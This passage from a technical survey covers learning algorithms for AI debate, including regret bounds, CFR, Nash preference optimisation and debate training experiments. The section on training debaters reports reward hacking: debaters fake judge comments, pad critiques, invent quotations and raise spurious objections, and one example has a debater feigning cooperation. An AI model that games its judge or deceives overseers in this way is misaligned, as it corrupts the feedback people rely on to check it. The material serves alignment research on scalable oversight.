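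Robinson's convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover this procedure. It requires exact best replies to the true average of past play in a two-player zero-sum game, and some of the 13 scenarios aren't zero-sum. Shen and colleagues leave the rate of convergence as an open problem. The procedure also replaces the average with a text summary, which may not preserve it. If Bob's past strategies were "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", he would choose each a third of the time under a faithful summary. If the summary led him to rotate through them in order instead, he would lose every round to an opponent who noticed.

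## Neural debaters: representing strategies compactly and training them by self-play

If Alice chooses from a list of sampled candidates, she can only use arguments that the base model produced. Training the model itself removes this limit. A neural network's weights determine the probability of every possible next token after every possible transcript, so they define a policy over all $2^{1000}$ arguments, including those never sampled. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, this policy fits in two gigabytes.

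The number of weights also limits the number of policies, $N$. As calculated earlier, a billion weights make $\ln N$ at most about $1.1\times10^{10}$, so Hedge would need about 550 billion rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1. If training changes only a million of the weights, Hedge would need about 550 million rounds.

These figures assume that Alice runs Hedge over settings of the weights, with a probability for each setting. In practice she follows a gradient, which has a much weaker guarantee.

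### Local regret

In the vacation game, Alice's expected payoff $x^\top Ay$ is linear in her probabilities $x$. Against a fixed opponent, shifting a little probability from a worse argument to a better one always raises her payoff, so a learner who improves by small steps can't get stuck. Payoffs aren't linear in the weights of a network, so a learner can get stuck at weights that no small step improves, even though better weights exist.

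Suppose Alice's network has a single weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1. At 0 it always raises the passport objection, at 1/2 always the price and at 1 always the heat, and in between it mixes the two nearest objections. Bob files fast passports 30% of the time, the cheap package 60% and the sea breeze 10%. Alice then wins 70% of debates at $\theta=0$, 40% at 1/2 and 90% at 1. If $\theta$ starts at 0.1, a small increase towards the heat objection makes her raise the price more often, which lowers her payoff. Gradient training therefore moves $\theta$ to 0 and leaves it there, with a regret of 0.2 per round.

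Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, point out that finding the best setting is NP-hard in general, even when the payoff function never changes. They propose a weaker target. Write $f_t(\theta)$ for Alice's expected payoff in round $t$, and $F_{t,w}$ for the average of the last $w$ of these functions. The projected gradient is the gradient with any part removed that would push $\theta$ out of its permitted range:

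$$g_t(\theta)=\tfrac1\eta\big(\Pi[\theta+\eta\nabla F_{t,w}(\theta)]-\theta\big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest permitted one. Local regret is the sum of its squared length at the weights Alice used:

$$\text{Local regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

In the one-weight example, with $\eta=0.05$ and $w=1$, Alice moves from 0.1 to 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. The projected gradient has length 0.6 in each of the first three rounds, 0.2 in the fourth and zero from then on. Her local regret is 1.12 however long the game lasts, but her external regret after 1,000 rounds is about 200.

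Hazan and colleagues analyse an algorithm that follows the gradient of $F_{t,w}$ uphill until the gradient is nearly zero, plays the result, and repeats. Its average local regret is of order $1/w^2$, the best possible order in the worst case. If slopes never exceed 1, a window of 30 rounds keeps the average squared gradient below about 0.01. The algorithm takes on the order of $Tw$ gradient steps in total. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) also achieves the optimal rate, in a setting with randomness and constraints.

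The window is necessary because an opponent can choose each round's slope after Alice has committed, but it also hides failures. Suppose Alice follows the leader in the earlier game where two arguments alternate between winning and losing. With $w=10$, the arguments' wins cancel inside the window, so her local regret over 101 rounds is at most 0.025, although her external regret is at least 50.

When both players have low local regret, they reach what Hazan and his co-authors call a smoothed local equilibrium, where neither can gain much, to first order, by slightly changing their weights against the recent average of the other's play. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) show in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* that stronger guarantees are limited when payoffs aren't concave in the players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium may not exist if each player must use a single setting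 of the weights. Equilibria in which the players randomise over settings do exist, but finding one is NP-hard.

They prove two positive results. If the possible deviations form a finite list $\Psi$, a player can keep regret against the whole list to order $\sqrt{T\ln|\Psi|}$, using computing time of order $\sqrt T\,|\Psi|$ per round. For instance, if Alice compared herself with a thousand stored networks, her average regret against them would fall to 0.1 in about 700 rounds, ignoring constants. The second result is that ordinary gradient descent reaches a point where small steps of length $\delta$ in a fixed direction gain at most an amount of order $\delta^2$, or about 0.0001 for a step of 0.01. Guaranteeing a bound of smaller order against all deviations of that length is NP-hard, even with only one player.

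### Splitting regret over a game tree

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard method for large games with hidden information, such as poker. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007. It keeps a separate regret for each decision point instead of each policy, because there are far too many policies to track.

Let $h$ be a transcript after which Alice must speak. Write $q_t(h)$ for the probability that Bob's choices in round $t$ lead to $h$, leaving out the probability of Alice's own earlier choices. Write $v_t(h,a)$ for her expected payoff after $h$ if she says $a$ and then plays as usual, and $v_t(h)$ for her expected payoff after $h$ under her current strategy. The counterfactual regret for not saying $a$ is

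$$R_T(h,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(h)\,\big[v_t(h,a)-v_t(h)\big].$$

Her external regret over complete policies is at most the sum of the worst positive regrets at the separate points:

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sum_h\max\big(0,\ \max_a R_T(h,a)\big).$$

It is therefore enough to run a simple no-regret algorithm at every decision point. CFR usually uses regret matching, as SearchBot did in Diplomacy.

Suppose Bob opens the vacation game with the cheap package 30% of the time. Alice has been choosing her reply at random, so she wins two thirds of those debates. She would win all of them with either the passport or the heat objection, and none with the price objection. After one round, her regrets for these replies are $0.3\times\frac13=0.1$ for passport and heat, and $-0.2$ for price. Under regret matching, she now chooses passport half the time and heat the other half, and wins every debate that starts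 this way.

Leaving out Alice's own probabilities matters when she has spoken earlier in the debate. Even if she rarely opens with the heat, she still learns how to follow up on that opening, and so can discover that it was better than it looked.

With three possible messages and three earlier turns, Alice has $7.6\times10^{12}$ policies, but CFR stores only 81 numbers, three for each of 27 transcripts. In a language debate, even the list of transcripts is too long to store. Treating each token as a separate decision reduces the number of actions at each point to the vocabulary size, perhaps 50,000, but a 200-token argument then has more than $10^{900}$ possible beginnings, each a decision point.

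Poker researchers first dealt with such numbers by merging similar situations, a method called abstraction. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that people often have to design the abstraction by hand, that it can miss important distinctions, and that a good one requires knowledge of the equilibrium the player is trying to find.

Deep CFR, their alternative, uses neural networks instead. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes its steps:

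1. The program plays through a limited number of partial paths in the tree.
2. It adds the regrets it finds to a buffer, which holds a random sample of those from all iterations.
3. It trains a new network on the buffer to predict the total regret of each action in each situation.
4. Regret matching on those predictions gives the next strategy.
5. A second buffer records the strategies themselves, so that another network can learn their average.

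Unlike a table, the network can make a prediction for a situation that has never come up. *DREAM* (2020) points out that Deep CFR needs a perfect simulator of the game so that it can try several actions from the same position. A debate between language models before a model judge meets this requirement, because a program can return to any point in the transcript and continue differently. Trying several continuations is much more expensive if the judge is a person.

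Deep CFR still compares every action at a decision point, which is feasible for a few poker bets but not for $2^{1000}$ messages. Agents for Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, first reduce the number of options. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) uses a version of Deep CFR that searches a few layers of the tree and plays out the rest of the game using the previous strategy. One of the agents it describes chooses among 13 fixed moves, such as "claim to be a Seer", and a language model turns the chosen move into speech. This brings back the drawbacks of abstraction, since one claim to be a Seer may be much more convincing than another.

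CFR can also provide a training signal. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) fine-tunes a language model using regrets from a conventional poker solver as rewards for each step, but no comparable solver exists for debate.

### Average and final strategies

The guarantees for CFR and Hedge apply to average play, but a training run ends with a single set of weights. Matching pennies is a simple game where this matters. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and otherwise Bob wins. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

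Suppose both use Hedge with a learning rate of 1, and Alice starts by showing heads 80% of the time while Bob starts at 50%. Bob learns to show tails, Alice follows him, Bob switches back to heads, and so on, with each swing wider than the last. Alice shows heads 7% of the time by round 9 and 99% of the time by round 19. But over the first 18 rounds, Alice averages 49% heads and Bob 58%. An opponent can win at most 51% of games against Alice's average strategy, but 99% against her strategy in round 19.

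Averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as averaging their strategies. In the one-weight example, the network with $\theta=0$ always raises the passport, and the network with $\theta=1$ always raises the heat. Choosing between them at random wins 80% of debates against Bob's mixture. The network with the average weight, 1/2, always raises the price and wins 40%.

Averaging the two networks' token probabilities at every step doesn't work either, because once an argument has begun "Your passport", only the passport network would normally have reached that point, so its predictions should get nearly all the weight. That leaves the method described earlier, picking a stored checkpoint at random for each debate. A thousand checkpoints, each with a billion 16-bit parameters, take up two terabytes.

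*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) makes a similar change to Deep CFR. It removes one source of error by not training a network to imitate the average strategy. In poker, it beat Deep CFR in direct play, and a best-responding opponent could win less from it.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Another remedy is to change the game so that the final strategies converge too. Suppose each player's payoff in matching pennies is reduced by $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their strategy from a fair coin. With $\tau=0.2$ and everything else as before, Alice shows heads 41% of the time in round 19, instead of 99%, and both players' strategies keep spiralling in towards 50%.

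The fair coin was a convenient reference because it is also the equilibrium. If Alice's reference were 80% heads, play would settle with Alice showing heads 55% of the time and Bob 38%. Alice could then win 62% of games by ignoring the penalty and always showing tails. A penalty lets the players use their last strategies, but those strategies form an equilibrium of the penalised game, which may differ from that of the original game.

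Training language models on preferences uses the same idea. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a symmetric game in which two policies each answer a prompt and a judge says which answer is better. This is like a debate in which each side makes one statement without seeing the other's. Each player maximises its win rate minus $\tau$ times its divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. A game makes sense here because a judge's preferences can be cyclic, as noted earlier.

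The algorithm plays against itself with a form of Hedge. Writing $\mathbb P(y\succ\pi_t)$ for the probability that response $y$ beats a response from the current policy, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha\tau}\,e^{\alpha\,\mathbb P(y\succ\pi_t)} .$$

Computing this directly would require a sum over every possible response to make the probabilities add up to one. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sum by working with the ratio of two responses' probabilities, because the total cancels. In each iteration, the current model writes pairs of responses, the judge picks the better one in each pair, and training brings the log-ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's as close as possible to a target. The target is the log-ratio the two earlier policies would give, plus $\alpha/2$. Averaged over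 many pairs, a response's gain is proportional to how often it wins, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate of its win rate.

The regret bound is of order $\max(B\tau,1)\sqrt{TD}$, where $D$ is the largest divergence of any permitted policy from the reference. $D$ replaces $\ln N$, as a divergence did when Hedge started from the base model. $B$ comes from an assumption that every policy the algorithm can reach keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^B$ of its probability under the reference. With $B=10$, a response that the reference produces once in a million samples can never have a probability above about 2%.

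Zhang and his co-authors prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, and that the last policy does too. With a suitable learning rate,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star,\pi_T)\le\frac{32\max(B\tau,1)^2}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the equilibrium. For $B=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, the bound falls to 0.1 after 32,000 iterations, each of which means sampling, judging and retraining. The theorem also assumes an exact update, whereas a network trained on finitely many pairs only approximates it.

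With an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, the method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a fixed opponent, so neither score measures the distance from equilibrium.

A smaller penalty $\tau$ brings the equilibrium closer to that of the original game, but training may then take far longer. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that standard iterative methods can have regret that grows exponentially in $1/\tau$, because sampling from the current policy explores too little. If the factor were $e^{1/\tau}$, halving $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise it from 22,000 to 485 million. They add a second policy that searches for responses the first has neglected. With additional oracles, one version of this method achieves regret of order $\log T$.

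### Regret measured in language models

A language model can also act as a learner without changing its weights, if its prompt contains a record of past rounds. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured how well GPT-4 and other models of that time did this. In each round, the model read the losses that every action would have had so far and gave a probability for each action. The prompt didn't mention regret. Most of the single-player tests had two actions, with losses that were random or followed a straight line or a wave over time.

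In most of these tests, average regret fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than Hedge and follow the perturbed leader. Results were similar when two to four models played repeated games against each other. When asked to explain their choices, the models tended to describe adding up past payoffs and randomising, which are the two components of follow the perturbed leader.

Park and colleagues had to judge from a limited number of rounds whether regret grew more slowly than $T$. One test checks whether average regret falls in most rounds. The other fits regret to a power of $t$ and checks whether the exponent is below 1. Neither can settle the question, because a regret of $1+0.2t$ grows linearly but passes both tests. Its average, $0.2+1/t$, falls in every round, and the fitted exponent is below 1.

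The size of the exponent is more informative. Over 500 rounds of random losses, the exponent was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 to 0.64 for Hedge. If these rates continued, GPT-4o would need about a hundred times as many rounds to halve its average regret, and Hedge about six times as many.

GPT-4 did badly against two kinds of opponent. It easily recognised the alternating sequence that defeats follow the leader, but when Park and his co-authors added noise to a similar sequence, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that its regret grew in proportion to $T$. The same happened with an opponent who always assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. A player who chooses one action with probability 70% loses an average of 7 per round to this opponent, while the better fixed action loses an average of at most 5. This opponent resembles Bob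 in debate training, who is rewarded for finding whatever Alice does predictably.

How the prompt describes past play also matters. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had language models repeatedly choose routes through a network in which traffic slows everyone down. They compared eight ways of describing the past. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when the models saw a summary instead of the full history, their regrets instead of their payoffs, and only their own choices. But in one test by Park and his co-authors, where losses alternated for a while and then stayed fixed, GPT-4 did much worse with a summary of totals than with the full history, presumably because totals hide the order of events.

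Training can target regret directly. Park and his co-authors generated many loss sequences and trained small Transformers to minimise their own regret on them, without telling them which action was right. These models had sublinear regret on both of the sequences that had defeated GPT-4. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, show what such training can produce in a very simple network, with one layer of attention. At one setting of its weights, the network adds up past loss vectors $\ell_s$ and plays

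$$\pi_t=\text{softmax}\Big(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Big),$$

which is Hedge with learning rate $k$. They prove that, for some $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, this setting is a stationary point of the training objective, so the gradient there is zero. A similar objective for swap regret has a stationary point that reproduces Blum and Mansour's method, with one attention head per action. A stationary point isn't necessarily where training ends up, though.

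Park and Ozdaglar write that off-the-shelf models still struggle with such tasks, but the experiments they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models. All of these tests also give the model a short list of actions, and Park's include the payoff of each one, which no prompt could do for $2^{1000}$ arguments.

### Training debaters against each other

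Debate training with language models has had mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, earlier attempts to train debaters had failed to make evaluators significantly more accurate. That paper gave each debater an answer to defend, whereas in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the first debater choose its own answer, which is closer to the original debate proposal.

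Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with shared weights and different prompts. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen and votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining fraction. The correct answers serve only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewards Alice for matching them.

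The two players share weights, and their rewards always add up to 1, apart from penalties for format and length, so a gradient of the summed rewards would be zero. Kenton and colleagues therefore train one message at a time. They choose a turn at random, keep the transcript up to that turn fixed, sample several versions of the next message and complete a debate from each. Only the sampled messages at that turn contribute to the gradient, each with its own player's reward. The differences between these rewards resemble counterfactual regrets at one decision point, restricted to the messages sampled. Deep CFR would store such differences and refit a network to the whole record, whereas Kenton and colleagues use them to guide a gradient step.

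| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked was more important. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob. With a critic, accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth both stayed near their peaks. This stability matters when nobody has the correct answers, because then nobody can tell when to stop training.

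Slower training could explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge. For stability, Kenton and his co-authors cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But the debate runs continued well past their peak accuracy, which they reached about 40% of the way through training and held for the rest. The four debate runs also differed in Bob's word limit or prompt, and the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is.

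Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, his critiques grew until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Because the long critiques won, a Bob with low regret would write them, so regret can't be used to distinguish them from good critiques.

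When Kenton and his co-authors weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and Alice replied in capital letters. The judge's verdicts were still more accurate with a critic than without one, and more accurate again when Alice could rebut the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found no benefit from rebuttals in debates between untrained models on code and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of their five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

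A debater that can recognise errors may still struggle to persuade a judge. In a separate experiment with fixed solutions, Kenton and his co-authors rewarded Bob for classifying the solutions correctly, and he learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with Qwen3-30B debaters and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. These two outcomes are compatible. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but Alice still does better by being right. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two experiments to easier problems, most of which the Qwen model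 could solve before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Neither study measures regret or distance from equilibrium. The closest evidence is a test in which Kenton and his co-authors played Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Her win rate against a fixed Bob rose until about 40% of the way through training, Bob's progress stopped somewhat earlier, and there was no clear cycling. The opponents came from within 5% of the same point in training, so the test could miss a slow cycle. It also covers only opponents that the training run produced.

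Playing every stored Alice against every stored Bob, which takes 400 pairings with 20 checkpoints of each, would give Alice's average external regret relative to the stored policies. This regret is the best single Alice's average score against all 20 Bobs, minus the average score of the 20 Alices when each plays the Bob from her own checkpoint. To look for weaknesses outside that set, one could freeze the final Alice and train a new Bob against her. His win rate would be a lower bound on a best reply's win rate, because training might miss a better Bob.

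## When the debaters must also learn how the judge decides

To use Hedge or the oracle algorithms, a debater must know how the judge would have ruled on arguments that nobody made. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict per round. They know only that the judge belongs to a given class of possible judges, and nobody tells them whether an answer was right.

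### The model

Each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives with two possible answers.
2. Alice, the proposer, picks one of them.
3. Alice and Bob, the responder, take turns making arguments, hers for the answer and his against it.
4. The judge reads the transcript and rules for one of the answers.

The judge's ruling depends only on the question and the transcript. For every question, there must be exactly one answer that Alice can defend successfully no matter what Bob says, and the model treats this as the true answer. Debaters who knew how the judge decides could therefore work out the true answer.

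Over $T$ rounds, let $M$ be the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which Alice's answer is false. Alice's loss $L_A$ is the number of rounds in which the judge rules against her answer, and Bob's loss $L_B$ is the number in which the judge rules for it. The debaters can see their losses but not $M$. Alice may win with a false answer because Bob misses the refutation, or lose with a true one because she argues badly.

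Regret compares each debater's losses with those of a debater who knew how the judge decides. Alice would never lose if she knew this, so her regret $R_A$ equals her number of losses, $L_A$. Even if Bob knew the judge, he would lose every round in which Alice gives the true answer and backs it with arguments that succeed against every reply. If there are $U$ of these irrefutable rounds, his regret is $R_B=L_B-U$, where $L_B$ is his number of losses. This is still external regret if an action is a complete debating policy, because a single policy suited to the real judge does as well as a debater who knew the judge.

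There were too many unrestricted policies for any useful guarantee, but here Alice needs to consider only one policy per possible judge. With $m$ judges in the class, she can put them in random order and argue as if the first were the real one, moving on to the next whenever she loses. Each loss rules out that judge, so on average she loses at most $(m-1)/2$ times, which is a useful bound for four judges but not for $2^{1000}$.

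### Why total regret limits mistakes

Lechner and colleagues prove that

$$M\le R_A+R_B .$$

Alice makes no mistake in an irrefutable round, so $M\le T-U$. Exactly one debater loses each round, so $T=L_A+L_B$. Substituting gives $M\le L_A+L_B-U$, where the right-hand side is the sum of the two regrets.

Two debaters who both keep their regret low will therefore rarely give wrong answers, even though neither is ever shown the right one. But rarely giving wrong answers doesn't guarantee low regret, because Alice can give the true answer every time and still lose half her debates.

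### Loss and regret as targets for the responder

Minimising worst-case loss gives no such protection. Suppose the debaters argue in every round about whether to go to Alaska or Bali. Alice argues from either the cost or the weather, and Bob replies by naming a destination. One of Alice's arguments is decisive, meaning that if she uses it, the judge rules for the right destination whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge rules for the destination Bob names. Neither debater knows which destination is right or which argument is decisive, so there are four possible judges. Say that Alaska is right and cost is the decisive argument.

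| Alice's answer and argument | Verdict if Bob names her destination | Verdict if Bob names the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, cost | Alaska | Alaska |
| Alaska, weather | Alaska | Bali |
| Bali, cost | Alaska | Alaska |
| Bali, weather | Bali | Alaska |

Alice tries the four combinations in random order and keeps each one until it loses. In the worst case she loses 1.5 rounds on average, and no strategy does better.

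Bob's worst-case loss is $T$ whatever he does, since Alice may choose Alaska and cost from the start. By this standard all his strategies are equally good, including always naming Alice's destination. If he does that, she wins with every combination except Bali and cost, so she settles on whichever of the other three she tries first. One time in three this is Bali and weather, so the expected number of mistakes is about $T/3$ (Lechner and colleagues prove that it is at least $T/4$). Alice loses only 0.25 rounds on average, so nobody could tell from the verdicts that anything is wrong.

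Bob's strategies do differ in worst-case regret. If he always names the other destination, he wins every round that he could have won, so his regret is zero. Alice then loses with every combination except Alaska and cost, and she finds that combination after 1.5 losses on average. The theorem limits her expected mistakes to 1.5. The actual figure is 1, because one of the losing combinations has the right answer and so doesn't count as a mistake.

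The example is a reason not to use worst-case loss as the standard, but it isn't a reason to stop rewarding Bob for winning. By the time Bob speaks, Alice has already determined whether the round is irrefutable, so his loss and regret for that round differ by a constant he can't change. Naming the other destination never does worse than agreeing, and ordinary training on verdicts would push him towards it. An agreeable Bob is a danger mainly if something other than the verdicts shapes his behaviour, such as a habit of agreeing from before debate training.

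If Alice keeps winning, she also has no reason to try other strategies. The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore relies on good human input and on exploration guarantees, which are assurances that training has covered enough alternative strategies.

### Opposing and cooperating debaters

Lechner and colleagues also argue that debaters who minimise regret against each other can do much worse than debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes. Their example has one easy question and an unlimited number of hard ones. On the easy question, the judge ignores the arguments and always rules correctly. The true answer to every hard question is no. On each hard question, one of Alice's two arguments is decisive, but she can't know which. If she picks the other, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob supports.

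When every round brings a new hard question, Alice can't avoid losing half the time, so the lowest worst-case regret she can guarantee is $T/2$. If she also answers the easy question at random every time it comes up, her worst-case regret is still $T/2$, so she counts as optimal. But when the easy question comes up in every round, she makes $T/2$ mistakes on average, even though the judge announces the right answer each time. Cooperating debaters answer no to every hard question, guess the first time they see the easy one, and copy the judge's verdict after that, so they make at most one mistake.

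This theorem shows only that regret-minimising debaters may fail, since an Alice who copies the verdict on the easy question is equally optimal by the same standard and makes at most one mistake. The failure is possible because winning is much harder than being right in this game, so a standard based on winning depends very little on whether Alice is right. Bob's hostility does not cause it, since the judge ignores him on the easy question and Alice already knows the answer to the hard ones.

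Another example from Lechner and colleagues is a better test of opposition. The true answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, and no question comes up twice. Each debater makes one of two arguments. Three of the four possible pairs lead the judge to the right verdict and one leads to the wrong verdict, and the misleading pair varies from question to question. Lechner and colleagues show that debaters who argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. If the debaters break ties by flipping a coin, the exact average approaches 2 as the game gets longer.

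Now suppose that Bob secretly knows the judge, that Alice still picks her argument at random, and that the misleading pairs are random too.

| Bob's behaviour | Alice's expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Argues at random | 2 |
| Tries to win | 1.5 |
| Tries to make Alice wrong | $T/2$ |

Alice can find the right answer by playing against a Bob who wants to win. When her answer is wrong, he can always reach the right verdict, so she loses. When her answer is right, he can beat her only if her argument belongs to the misleading pair, which happens half the time. A win therefore proves her answer right, and she can alternate between yes and no until she wins.

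If Bob only pretends to cooperate, he can use the misleading pair whenever Alice's argument allows it, whichever answer she gave. The verdict is then right exactly half the time, and Alice learns nothing. In this game, she is safer with an opponent who wants to win than with a partner whose motives she can't check.

### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues use a tree to calculate the lowest achievable number of mistakes for cooperating debaters. Each node holds a question and the verdict on the previous round, and has a branch for every combination of answer and transcript the debaters could produce next. For each path through the tree, at least one judge in the class must agree with all the verdicts along it.

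Several judges may still be possible at the end of a path, and they may imply different true answers. Write $m(h,q)$ for the number of mistakes on path $q$ if $h$ gives the true answers, and $\mathcal H_q$ for the set of such possibilities that remain. The debaters choose the path, and the worst remaining possibility determines its score. The debate learning dimension is the highest score that any tree $\mathcal T$ can force:

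$$\mathrm{DLdim}=\sup_{\mathcal T}\ \min_{q\in\mathcal T}\ \max_{h\in\mathcal H_q} m(h,q).$$

This is exactly the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee, provided that they don't randomise and the judge never errs.

For example, suppose the debaters must say whether a program is safe. The program has eight functions, at most one of which is faulty, and the judge rules "unsafe" only if a debater points to the faulty one. Together, Alice and Bob can check two functions per round, so they need at most four rounds. If they propose "safe" in two of those rounds and "unsafe" in the other two, they make at most two mistakes.

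The debaters can't guarantee fewer than two mistakes. After three verdicts of "safe", two functions remain unchecked, so either answer could be true. With only two possible answers, at least two of the debaters' three proposals were the same, and both were wrong if the other answer is true. The dimension is therefore 2.

The Littlestone dimension of this problem is 1, because a learner who saw the true answer after the first round would never be wrong again. The debaters never see it, so the tree must count mistakes under every remaining possibility. Each branch also includes a transcript because the debaters' arguments determine what they find out, unlike in ordinary online learning, where the feedback is the same whatever the learner says.

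Debate learning dimension can also grow in proportion to the number of judges in the class, whereas Littlestone dimension grows at most logarithmically. A program with $4d$ functions gives a class of $4d+1$ judges with debate learning dimension $d$, about a quarter of the number of judges. With a thousand functions, the dimension is 250, although there are still only two possible answers.

Randomising also matters much more than in ordinary online learning. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) characterises the best expected number of mistakes for an online learner who randomises, which is never less than half the Littlestone dimension. In the game with misleading pairs, the debate learning dimension is infinite, yet debaters who argue at random make only about two mistakes. The dimension is infinite because,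 if the debaters' choices are predictable, the misleading pair can be the one they are about to use, so every sequence of verdicts fits both answers.

The tree is adapted from one in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025). In that paper, a learner labels examples, and a teacher corrects each mistake with an explanation, such as that an animal isn't a zebra because it has no stripes. In one of the paper's problems, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, but a learner who receives explanations makes at most one mistake. The learner sees every mistake, so the tree can count them as they happen.

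### Wrong verdicts

These results assume that the judge always follows the rule. Suppose instead that up to $k$ verdicts may be wrong, placed wherever they do the most harm. In the program example, the judge could overlook the faulty function $k$ times, so the debaters must point to every function $k+1$ times before ruling it out. By the same counting argument, debaters who don't randomise make at least $d(k+1)$ mistakes in the worst case. With a thousand functions and ten wrong verdicts, this bound is 2,750 mistakes, compared with 250 when the judge is never wrong.

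An ordinary online learner loses far less. If it saw an answer after every round and ten of those answers were wrong, it could choose between "safe" and "unsafe" with at most 21 mistakes. For any class of Littlestone dimension $L$, Filmus and colleagues prove that when $k$ answers are wrong, the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomised learner can guarantee is $k$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{kL}+L$, counting mistakes against the answers shown, including the wrong ones. If a fixed small share of the answers is wrong, the learner's error rate approaches that share.

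Debaters can't avoid the factor of $d$ by randomising. Lechner and colleagues prove that every learner makes on the order of $kd$ mistakes in this example. Their proof gives a lower bound of $kd-\frac14$, but it assumes that both answers remain equally likely after a long run of "safe" verdicts. Each such verdict is some evidence that the program is safe, and allowing for this reduces the bound to $kd/2-\frac14$, which is still of order $kd$.

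They also give an algorithm that works for any class of dimension $d$ and makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average:

1. Alice and Bob run $4k$ copies of the optimal error-free algorithm.
2. In each round, they propose the answer that most copies favour.
3. They pick one copy at random, use its arguments, and show the verdict to that copy alone.

A wrong verdict can affect only one copy, so at least $3k$ copies have received only correct verdicts. Each of these makes at most $d$ mistakes in the rounds where it is picked, so together they make at most $4kd$. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least $2k$ copies are wrong, and at least $k$ of those have received only correct verdicts. The chance of picking one of these $k$ copies is at least a quarter, so the expected number of majority mistakes is at most $4 \cdot 4kd = 16kd$.

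The bound is useful only if verdicts are nearly always right. Guessing at random gives $T/2$ mistakes, and $16kd$ is smaller only when the share of wrong verdicts is below $1/(32d)$. That threshold is about 3% for $d=1$ and one in 8,000 for $d=250$. A constant smaller than 16 may be possible, but the lower bound means the tolerable share has to shrink as $d$ grows.

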